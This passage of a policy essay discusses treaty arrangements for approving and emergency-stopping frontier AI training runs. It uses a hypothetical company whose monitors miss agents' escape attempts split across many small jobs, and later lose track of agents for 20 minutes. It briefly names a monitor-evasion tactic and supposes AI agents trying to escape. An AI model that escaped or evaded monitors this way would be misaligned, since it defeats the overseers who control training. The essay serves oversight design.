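| Who can stop the run again | The director | The chief inspector, for 30 days |

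Suppose Northgate's monitors often miss escape attempts that agents split across many small jobs. The agency's inspectors repeat the company's own tests, which include no split attempts, and the monitors catch 99 out of 100 attempts. The director approves the run on April 28.

When the roles are divided, one of the two teams has never seen Northgate's tests and designs its own. Northgate's monitors catch only 82 of that team's 100 attempts. Seven of the nine scientists find that Northgate has not met the condition, so the council has nothing to approve, and the company must repair its monitors and apply again.

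The benefit came from the second testing team, not from the panel or the council. A single agency could get most of it by hiring a second team, without the longer procedure. If the monitors had worked properly, Northgate would have waited eleven extra weeks for the same answer. The panel could shorten that wait by reading test results as they arrive.

A single agency would find it harder to separate judging whether the safety condition is met from deciding whether to end the halt. Suppose both teams and all nine scientists are satisfied, but China votes no. The halt continues, which may be a mistake, but everyone can see that China refused for some reason other than the safety condition, and other governments can ask what it wants. If China instead put private pressure on the director of a single agency, he could refuse to end the halt and present his refusal as a technical finding.

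Responsibility would still be unclear unless the treaty specified who was accountable for what. The treaty could require each government on the council to sign its vote and give reasons, even when it merely followed the scientists.

### Who can stop training again

Suppose Northgate gets its approval, and 40 days into training its monitors lose track of a group of agents for 20 minutes. Northgate's staff can stop the run fastest, and the treaty should require them to. But the company loses money every day the run is stopped, so someone else needs the power to stop it too. An inspector in the data centre could act within minutes, whereas a council might need days to meet and could then disagree.

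The inspector should not wait until she is sure of the danger before stopping a run. If a 30-day stop costs $400 million and an escaped model would do $100 billion of harm, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of an escape is above 0.4 percent. If she stopped runs at exactly that level of risk, 249 of every 250 stops would be false alarms. She would therefore need protection from dismissal and lawsuits, and Northgate would need a quick way to resume. Putting every brief stop through the full procedure would take months, and inspectors would soon hesitate to stop anything.

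The body that approved a run knows the evidence best, which is a reason to let it order the stop. But ordering a stop would mean admitting that its approval might have been wrong. That may be partly why the FAA, which had certified the Boeing 737 MAX, grounded it later than China and the European Union did. Japan's nuclear regulator did force a Sendai reactor it had approved to shut down, but the operator had missed a fixed deadline, so nobody at the regulator had to admit a mistake. If the same body both approves and stops runs, written triggers for stopping would help. Without them, the power to stop a run should belong to someone who did not sign the approval.

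Scher and colleagues give their treaty's technical body the power to pause any run it monitors, or a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe. But as the treaty is drafted, the United States or China could apparently veto a pause, even if the run belonged to one of its own companies. The body's Director-General serves four years and needs the consent of both governments for a second term, so either could refuse reappointment over a pause it opposed. A single, longer term would remove that threat.

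Any emergency stop also needs a default rule for when the governments deciding its future disagree. Suppose the United States and China had to agree. If the stop ended by default, the United States could free its own company by refusing to extend it. If the stop continued by default, China could keep that company idle by refusing to end it. A tribunal whose members came from countries without frontier developers would be a better judge of whether the stop should continue, because their countries would have no company that could benefit from either decision.

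A rival could also provoke a stop. Finke warns that if a halt could end only when AI had caused no recent incidents, someone who wanted the halt to continue might cause incidents on purpose. Such a person might set off Northgate's alarms too. The inspectors would have to find out what set off the alarm before letting the run continue, but if an intruder had done it from inside the cluster, the intrusion would be a good reason to keep the run stopped.
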